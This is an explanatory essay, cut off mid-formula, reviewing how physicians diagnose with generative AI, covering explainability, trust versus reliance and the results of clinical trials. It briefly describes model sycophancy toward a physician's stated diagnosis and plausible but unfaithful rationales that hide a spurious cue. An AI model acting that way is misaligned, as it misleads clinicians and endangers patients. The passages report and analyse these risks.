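# Explainability and trust when physicians diagnose with generative AI

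## What is it for a physician and a generative model to diagnose together?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Its newest form is the generative model, an AI model that produces new text or images. Most generative models in medicine are large language models (LLMs), which take text and answer in text. Vision-language models also take images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. A physician can describe a patient to either kind of model and get back a diagnosis and an argument for it in ordinary medical prose.

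Much of the appeal of diagnosing with a generative model is that it can argue for its answer, since a physician who can see why a model reached an answer should be able to catch its mistakes. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2026) defines explainability as a model's ability to present its internal workings in a form people can understand. A model's argument may read like a colleague's reasoning without showing those workings. A physician may also follow bad advice or ignore good advice, regardless of the argument that comes with it.

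### One patient, and where a model can enter

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has coughed for three weeks. His physician learns that he sweats at night, has lost five kilograms and has smoked for thirty years. She orders a chest X-ray, which shows a hazy white patch (an "opacity") in the upper part of the right lung. She ranks the possible causes, with bacterial pneumonia first, then tuberculosis, then lung cancer. This ranked list is her differential diagnosis, and she revises it with each new finding. When antibiotics bring no improvement, she moves pneumonia down the list. A sputum test then finds tuberculosis bacteria, which settles the final diagnosis. She will still want a later X-ray to make sure the patch clears, because a tumour can sit in the same place.

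*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines clinical reasoning as a loop of gathering evidence, forming and evaluating hypotheses, and deciding on treatment. It distinguishes ways of working with AI by when the physician sees the model's answer. She may see it together with the case, after committing to her own diagnosis, or only when she asks for help.

The help she receives also varies. If she writes down "pneumonia" before the model returns "tuberculosis", she has a second opinion. She can also ask for a list of candidates before she settles on a diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) tested this kind of help with twenty American internists. A vision-language model can turn the X-ray, plus the patient's age and symptoms, into a draft report for a radiologist to correct. Or she can hold a conversation with the model, mentioning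 the failed antibiotics and asking why cancer ranks so low and which test to order next. Conversation is the most flexible of these arrangements, but it exposes the model to her opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards the view its user has expressed, so if a physician types "I think this is pneumonia", the model may return the same diagnosis with better arguments for it.

### How the answer comes about

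Older medical AI mostly consisted of classifiers. *CheXNet* (2017), a well-known example, is a 121-layer neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map of the areas that most indicate it. For the coughing man, it might return 0.8 and a coloured blot over the right upper lung. Such a classifier cannot return "tuberculosis" because it has no such label, and it gives the physician no argument to dispute.

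A language model works by continuing text. Truhn and Kather (2026), in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, give the example of a sentence about untreated prostate cancer that breaks off at "the PSA level is". PSA is a blood marker for the disease, and in training the model learns to give "elevated" a higher probability than "low". The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes how layers of "attention" connect scattered parts of the input and further layers transform the result to predict the next token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a page of diagnosis.

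If the input lists three weeks of cough, night sweats, weight loss and an upper-lobe opacity, "tuberculosis" becomes a likely continuation of "the most probable diagnosis is". If the next word is "because", the model generates reasons in the same way. Those reasons need not describe the computation that made "tuberculosis" likely. The model also keeps generating text when it lacks the relevant knowledge, so it may produce a confident false statement, known as a hallucination. *Understanding the Inner Workings* uses words such as "reasoning" and "attention" only in a qualified sense, without attributing human mental states to the model, which is a sensible way to read them here too.

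Images require an extra stage. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a vision encoder extracts features from the picture and an adapter converts them into "visual tokens". The language model then continues from a sequence containing both these and the tokens of the written question. This design lets the image influence the answer but does not guarantee that it will. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that some vision-language models answer from language patterns and largely disregard the image. The man's history alone points towards tuberculosis, so a model could give that answer without using the image. Visual grounding is the extent to which an answer depends on what is in the picture.

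### Kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. It is the standard explanation for a classifier and still dominates research with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging AI. In 37 of them, the explanations scored image regions or other inputs by importance. Eleven used examples, which include similar past cases. With these, the physician would see earlier X-rays that the system treats as close to the current one, along with their diagnoses. *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* likens this to the way people compare a new situation with past experience. The review has no category for free-text reasons, so most of its findings about explanations concern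 types other than the text a physician now reads from a chatbot.

That text comes in several forms. A written rationale is a justification in prose, often given after the answer, such as "The upper-lobe location and the night sweats favour tuberculosis." A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before or with its answer. A model generates its answer from input that includes any steps it has already written, so those steps can affect the answer, though they may not. A rationale written after the answer cannot have affected it. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to tie reasoning steps to parts of medical images. They assembled 12,000 images on which experts had drawn boxes, linked each box to a step of reasoning, and used the results to train and test vision-language models.

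Citations usually depend on retrieval, in which the system searches a chosen collection, such as current guidelines, and gives the passages it finds to the language model. The physician can then open the guideline and read it. Truhn and Kather warn that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, since a model can attribute a sentence to the wrong source or paraphrase beyond what the source supports. A citation also helps her check the claim more than it helps her check how the model reached it, because the guideline may well support the diagnosis even if the passage played no part in producing it.

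Some systems add a confidence score. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely a person's or system's confidence matches how often they are right. If the system is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the diagnoses it scores at 80 per cent will be correct.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

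Suppose the man's X-ray carries a small printed code from a chest clinic where most patients have tuberculosis, and the model learned in training to associate the code with the disease. The model's answer depends on the code, but its rationale cites the opacity and the night sweats, as a good physician's would. The rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because it leaves out the code. A heat map that highlighted the code would be faithful, though it would look absurd to a radiologist. Lago and colleagues make the same point with a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using information in the background of the image.

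The model happened to be right about this man. The next patient from the same clinic may have cancer, and the model could write an equally plausible paragraph for tuberculosis, with nothing in it to make his physician suspicious. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* discusses a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. The same is probably true in a clinic. Plausibility is also much easier to assess, since a panel of physicians can rate it by reading, while researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

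### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

A convincing explanation may change how a physician feels about a model, or what she does with its advice, and studies often use the word "trust" for both. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for keeping them apart. Trust is an attitude: the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour that follows from the advice. Questionnaires measure trust. For reliance one has to watch decisions, and where the decision is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice:

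weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the physician first puts the chance of tuberculosis at 30 per cent, the model returns 80 per cent and she settles on 55, she has moved 25 of the 50 points towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 25/50, or 0.5.

People's trust in a system, which is an attitude, can differ from how much they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by self-report. So when a study finds that physicians trust a model more with explanations, it often doesn't show whether they diagnosed any differently.

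Because most diagnoses are names rather than numbers, researchers usually measure adherence (giving the same diagnosis as the model) and overriding (giving a different one). Either can happen when the model is right or wrong, so there are four outcomes. This table lists them under the names Mishra and colleagues use. The patient is again the man with tuberculosis.

| | Physician adheres | Physician overrides |
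|---|---|---|
| Model is right: "tuberculosis" | Correct adherence: he gets the right treatment | Detrimental override: she stays with pneumonia |
| Model is wrong: "pneumonia" | Detrimental adherence: she stops looking | Corrective override: she diagnoses tuberculosis |

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, or detrimental adherence, and overriding it when it is right is under-reliance, or detrimental override. Behind these errors are automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and automation neglect, the tendency to give a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. In diagnosis, unlike in yes-or-no tasks, a physician can rightly reject the model's answer and still be wrong, for example by rejecting "pneumonia" and then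 settling incorrectly on cancer.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a physician separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100. One physician copies every answer and gets 80 right. Another accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers but rejects the other 10 and misdiagnoses those patients. She also replaces 10 of the 20 wrong answers with the right diagnosis, so she too gets 80 right. Only the second physician would give patients any protection if the model got worse.

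Agreement is ambiguous too. If a physician and the model both answer "tuberculosis", she may have followed the model or already thought so herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore measures reliance only where the person's first answer was recorded and either the person or the AI was right, but not both. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports similar measures for dermatologists. They switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (about 10 per cent) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (about 86 per cent) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. This pattern reflects reluctance to change their answers more than an ability to tell when the AI was right. It also seems at odds with *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*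 (2022), which identifies over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments on AI advice. Expertise may explain some of the difference, since the dermatologists kept to their own answers more than members of the public did in a comparable experiment on judging when works of art were made.

### Physician alone, model alone, both together

A study can measure the physician alone, the model alone, and the physician with the model. Comparing the assisted physician with each of the other two shows whether the tool helps the physician and whether the physician adds anything to the model. Comparing the physician alone with the model alone shows which is more accurate on the test cases, but it is a poor guide to how they would do together. For this reason, Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* for evaluating clinician and system as a unit, and reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone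 outscored the physicians who had access to it. Similar results occur outside medicine. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Physicians look things up, so a study has to define what diagnosing "alone" means. In the 2023 study of candidate lists, the internists first worked through each case unaided. They then tried again, either with internet search and other resources or with the language model and, if they wished, search. Because both groups made a second attempt, any gain from simply thinking again would appear in both and would not be attributed to the model.

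Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis listed is correct. Top-3 and top-5 accuracy are the shares in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three or five. If our patient has tuberculosis and the physician ranks it second, the case counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1.

Most such studies use clinical vignettes, which are written patient cases that sometimes include images. A vignette usually lists symptoms such as night sweats, whereas in the clinic someone has to think to ask about them. The physicians whom Xu and colleagues interviewed emphasized this difference, because patients do not volunteer everything at once. In that study, eight physicians and six language models had to question a virtual patient, run by a language model that was instructed to disclose only what it was asked about.

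## Do physicians diagnose better with a generative model than without one?

In a randomized trial at the end of 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American physicians, about half of them residents still in specialist training. They gave 25 of them GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The other 25 could use their normal resources, such as Google or the reference site UpToDate, but no language model. Everyone had an hour for up to six clinical vignettes. The median score per case was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 by itself had a median score of 92 per cent, and the researchers' statistical estimate put it 16 points above the physicians who worked without it.

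### What the scores measured

A score of 76 per cent means that physicians earned 76 per cent of the available points, not that they got 76 per cent of the diagnoses right. They filled in a grid for each case, and graders marked it without knowing who had used GPT-4. For the man with the three-week cough, a physician might list pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer and earn a point for each, because all three are plausible. For each diagnosis, she could earn up to two more points for findings that supported it and up to two for findings against it, such as the failed antibiotics in the case of pneumonia. The best final diagnosis earned two points, a plausible one earned one, and sensible next steps, such as a sputum test, earned the rest. A physician whose final diagnosis was pneumonia instead of tuberculosis might therefore lose only one point out of about twenty.

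The grid gives more credit for a complete argument than for a correct answer. Goh and colleagues intended this, because accuracy alone reveals little about how a physician reasons. But the format also suits a language model, which can fill every box at length in seconds, so some of the 16-point lead may come from thoroughness. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being correct compared with physicians without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.7 to 2.8.

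The trial was also small. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. The estimate for GPT-4 alone comes from three runs through six cases, and its interval is 2 to 30 points.

### Why access may not have been enough

Goh and colleagues suspect that differences in prompting help explain why GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who had access to it. The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and entered it with the full vignette and the questions. The physicians got no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 with access had used a language model less than once a month or never. Someone who types a short question about one symptom gives the model much less information than the researchers did.

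Alternatively, GPT-4 may have given the physicians good answers that they didn't use. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because the physicians didn't have to write down a diagnosis before consulting the model. Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, leaned towards the first explanation, saying in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that physicians probably need formal training in how to use AI.

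Physicians did score higher with GPT-4 in the group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). It dealt mainly with the choice of tests and treatment, known as management, where questions often have no single right answer. For example, a two-centimetre nodule in the upper lung may call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, and for repeat scans in a patient with a short life expectancy. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through five vignettes in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 per cent and those without it 35.7 per cent, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent.

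The scoring again favoured fuller answers, since wrong statements lost no points and longer responses tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit shrank to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case. The researchers separately rated how harmful the answers could have been, and judged that similar shares could have led to severe harm with GPT-4 (7.7 per cent) and without it (7.5 per cent).

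On the few questions in this trial that were about diagnosis, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher (interval 3 to 21). Both trials used GPT-4 and began in the same week, so an improved model cannot explain why only one found a diagnostic benefit. The remaining explanations are the cases, the scoring, the physicians or chance. I can only guess, but direct questions may be easier than a grid to pass on to a chatbot.

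### Training, difficulty and the comparison chosen

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 60 physicians who had all taken a course on AI, including the use of language models. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and gave them 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, which experts graded on a rubric much like that of Goh and colleagues. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 32.2. Because all the physicians had taken the course, this difference doesn't show whether the training helped.

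But the control group had taken the course too, so the trial shows how much a model helps trained physicians, but not whether the training made the difference. To test that, researchers would have to randomize the training itself. Another possible explanation is the control group's low score. Physicians who start at 43 per cent have far more room to improve than those who start at 74 per cent, as the Americans did, although the comparison is rough because the participants and graders differed.

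Difficulty also seems to matter within a single study. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice in April and May 2025. GPT-4o played the patients in 260 consultations drawn from 40 deliberately hard cases. In 140 of these consultations, physicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that listened to the conversation, displayed a changing list of diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

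The physicians' adjusted top-3 accuracy was 74.6 per cent with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Top-1 accuracy rose from 47.8 to 57.0 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance. The benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases, where top-3 accuracy rose by 44 percentage points, while on the easiest quarter of cases it fell by 8 points.

Those two extremes probably overstate the pattern. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if unassisted physicians had often failed it in the same study, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. A case could count as hard because three physicians happened to do badly, which would make the assisted physicians look better by comparison. The reverse applies to easy cases. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. They also found a possible harm. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians'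 first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, against 19 of 47 where the suggestion was hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The unassisted physicians in Spain could not look anything up, which makes a benefit easier to find. In a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, the control group could use any resource except language models, according to the registration listed in Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports the results for 82 randomized physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, who were given three cases of uncommon diseases. Top-1 accuracy was 33.3 per cent with Prof. Valmed and 35.0 per cent without it. Physicians with the tool took an average of 94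 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

Before they consulted Prof. Valmed, the physicians in that group had been right in 22 per cent of cases. They improved with the tool, but no more than their colleagues did with ordinary resources. This isn't surprising, since Prof. Valmed alone also put the right disease first only 33.3 per cent of the time. The tool saved time, but it also raised the physicians' average confidence from 39 to 57 per cent, so they remained much surer than their accuracy justified.

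A study with stronger models found larger gains, though its design is weaker. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested 42 Chinese orthopaedic physicians on 40 vignettes, each about a different rare disease. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 90 per cent of the cases correctly. The physicians first diagnosed every case unaided, then diagnosed the same cases again that day with one model's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among the 27 mid-career physicians and from 59 to 83 per cent among the 15 senior ones. No control group rediagnosed the cases without a model, so some of the gain may come from a second look. A second look alone seems unlikely to add 25 points on rare diseases, especially as the physicians could not consult other sources in between.

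### The gap between the model alone and the physician with it

Physicians often end up somewhere between their own unaided score and the model's. One can express how far they get as a fraction:

share of the gap closed = (with model − without model) / (model alone − without model)

A share of 0 means the model did not help, a share of 1 means physicians with the model did as well as the model alone, and a share above 1 would mean they did better. The table gives the share for the studies in which the model scored higher than unaided physicians. The studies used different scoring scales, so only the last column can be compared between rows, and only loosely.

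| Study | Model and time of testing | Without model | With model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74 | 76 | 92 | 0.11 |
| *GPT-4 assistance* | GPT-4, November 2023 to April 2024 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 0.91 |
| *The impact of large language models* | Language model, December 2024 to May 2025 | 42.6 | 71.4 | about 83 | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career | 2025 model, published July 2026 | 42.2 | 68.8 | 90 | 0.56 |
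| Li and colleagues, senior | 2025 model, published July 2026 | 58.7 | 83.3 | 90 | 0.79 |

The shares are imprecise, particularly where the model's score comes from few runs. Still, the result of Goh and colleagues looks more like an exception than the rule, and none of the shares exceeds 1. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between assisted physicians and their assistant alone. On this evidence, using a model often improves physicians' written answers, but there is little sign that their involvement improves on what the model produces alone.

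A share near 1 can have more than one cause. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Wei Xing notes that physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone on the management cases, and suggests that they may have deferred to it without noticing. This is possible, but equal averages do not establish it, because physicians could also match GPT-4's average by correcting some of its mistakes and rejecting some of its good advice.

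*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the study that prompted Xing's comment, compared physicians with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1 series, which generates a long chain of thought before it answers. The study used o1-preview for the vignettes and the full o1 for real emergency records. Both models date from late 2024, when the same researchers posted an earlier version of the paper under the bolder title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

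The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes teaching cases that it chooses for their difficulty. On 143 of these cases, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78 per cent and ranked it first for 52 per cent.

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview the cases from both GPT-4 trials. On the six diagnostic vignettes, it scored a median of 97 per cent, too close to GPT-4's 92 to count as an improvement. On the five management vignettes, it scored 89 per cent, compared with 42 for GPT-4 alone, 41 for physicians with GPT-4 and 34 for physicians without it.

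The management result needs some caution because the physicians' scores came from the earlier trial, so graders did not compare the two sets of answers side by side, and the rubric still took no points off for wrong statements. A model that lists more options can score higher on such a rubric without judging any better. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter published by allenlimd, argues that one cannot cleanly attribute the 55-point gap to a superior model. That seems right, although longer lists alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

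The emergency cases are more convincing because nobody had cleaned up the records. Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital and asked o1 and two attending physicians for a differential diagnosis at three points in each case. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from o1. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for the two physicians. At admission, the figures were 82 per cent for o1 and 79 and 70 per cent for the physicians.

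Everyone in this comparison worked from text, so the two physicians could not see the patient, hear how breathless he was or ask him another question. The urgent decision in an emergency department is also often where to send a patient rather than which disease to diagnose. No physician in the study worked with o1, so the results show that a strong second opinion was available by the end of 2024, but not what physicians would have done with it.

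### Accuracy with real patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system that takes the patient's history itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE then presented possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and, because of delays, on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

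Eight weeks later, three internists read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and put it first in 56 per cent. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's differential diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' management plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

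These figures favour AMIE in one way, because no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. The final answer in those cases was largely the judgement of a clinician who had usually been given AMIE's list. If the clinician took a diagnosis from that list, AMIE would be counted as correct whether or not it was. On the other hand, the clinicians could examine the patient and use tests, and AMIE could not.

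The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the clinicians diagnosed better with the transcript. In 57 per cent of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to read it, the clinician thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one to prevent harm. But there were only 100 conversations, so the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

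### Whether physicians took over the model's text

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The researchers randomized patients at two hospitals in western China and analysed 2,069 of them. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and the rest went straight to the specialist. PreA ran on a model they call GPT-4.0 mini. After the interview, it wrote a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialists read for an average of 15 seconds.

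Consultations were 29 per cent shorter when patients had used PreA alone (3.1 minutes) than when they had not (4.4 minutes). Patients also found communication easier. The trial did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct, so the time saved could be due to better preparation or less thought.

Tao and colleagues checked the notes for signs that physicians thought less when they had a PreA report. If specialists were copying PreA's conclusions, notes written after a report should differ systematically from notes written without one, so the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.57. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and regard this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the model's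 text directly.

It is good evidence against wholesale pasting but weaker evidence against influence, because a specialist can accept a diagnosis from PreA and write it down in her usual five words. In more than a quarter of cases, the notes contained no diagnosis. When they did, it agreed with PreA's more than nine times out of ten, which could mean that the specialists followed the report or that most cases were straightforward. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features, so the suggestions probably influenced at least some decisions.

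### Fewer errors, but the same outcomes

The largest body of evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, so results there may not carry over to physicians. Penda and its electronic records vendor developed AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study Penda ran with OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits.

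The interface can matter a great deal, as the history of AI Consult shows. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician leaves an important field in the record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. When it ran the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It may also matter whether the clinician or the model assesses the case first, which Everett and colleagues tested in a trial of two workflows.

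Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The effect grew once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. But the reviewers could judge only what was in the records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better documentation. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

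A later randomized trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which still used GPT-4o. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI, at 0.77 times those of the control group, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. This estimate is weak evidence because adjustment changed its direction. The experts attributed no serious adverse event to the tool.

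The clinical work did seem to improve. According to a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates, blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Better diagnoses could fail to show up in the main result because many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician decides, and some mistakes take longer than two weeks to do damage. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a murmur in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One story cannot establish a benefit, but if the child had been sent home with that defect, the case might well have counted as a success after 14 days.

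### Older models in the trials, faster models in the clinic

Every model in these trials is now well behind the best that physicians can use. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and the Penda trial came out about a year after its last patient enrolled. Part of the lag comes from the time it takes to recruit, follow up and publish. Another part comes from the need for fast responses. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice is useless during a visit. The Spanish assistant used GPT-4o and its smaller version for the same reason, and the AMIE study switched to a lighter model halfway through. So the model that scores highest on a benchmark may not be the one clinicians get, even in the same year.

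Better models should remove some of the obstacles. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time can help physicians more than Prof. Valmed, which was right 33 per cent of the time, and the orthopaedic physicians improved a great deal with such a tool. But they were still less accurate than the tool alone, and a model's accuracy can rise faster than physicians' ability to recognize when it is right.

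Improvements in patient outcomes will be harder to achieve, or at least to measure. Treatment fails in only 2 per cent of Penda's patients, so a trial would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1.6 per cent. It would need even more because each clinician treats many of the patients. Studying sicker patients or following patients for longer would do more than a better model to make an effect on outcomes detectable.

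## Does showing the model's reasoning make physicians more accurate?

A physician who sees a model's answers is less accurate than the model only if she rejects its right answers more often than she corrects its wrong ones. Many of the assisted physicians in the trials so far were less accurate than the model. Seeing its reasoning ought to help them do better.

Two experiments published in 2026 tested this by attaching different explanations to an AI's diagnosis. In one, radiologists did best when they saw a chain of thought. In the other, primary care physicians improved least when they saw a written explanation. These results seem to conflict, but both are less certain than they first appear, and the explanations were produced in different ways.

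### A diagnosis, a list or a chain of thought

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists online in late November 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case included a few lines of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The original challenge is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis.

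The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. Another 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, 30 saw a five-item differential diagnosis with a short justification for each item, and 23 saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The February 2024 version of GPT-4 was nearly two years old when the radiologists used it.

Radiologists shown the model's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the diagnosis alone nor the differential diagnosis was clearly better than no help.

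| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 alone | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Differential of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Some figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues split the results by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. With a chain of thought, there is only one figure for wrong diagnoses because none came with a correct explanation.

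Length alone does not explain the ranking, because the differentials helped least even though they averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189. The "bare" diagnosis averaged 63 words, most of them restating the case, so the experiment compared a fuller explanation with a thin one rather than with none.

The differential did badly because of the seven cases in which its first item was wrong. In three of them, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists still gave the first item as their own answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. They cite older research in which people tended to overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why radiologists would pass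 over a correct diagnosis that was on the list. They may have done so because they trusted the ranking.

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about 30 per cent of the time when it gave a chain of thought, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time when it gave the diagnosis with hardly any explanation. These figures don't show that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes.

### Where the seven points came from

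A simple formula helps to show what an explanation can and cannot change. Let p be the share of cases the model gets right. Let a be the physician's adherence when the model is right, and let r be how often she is right when the model is wrong. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

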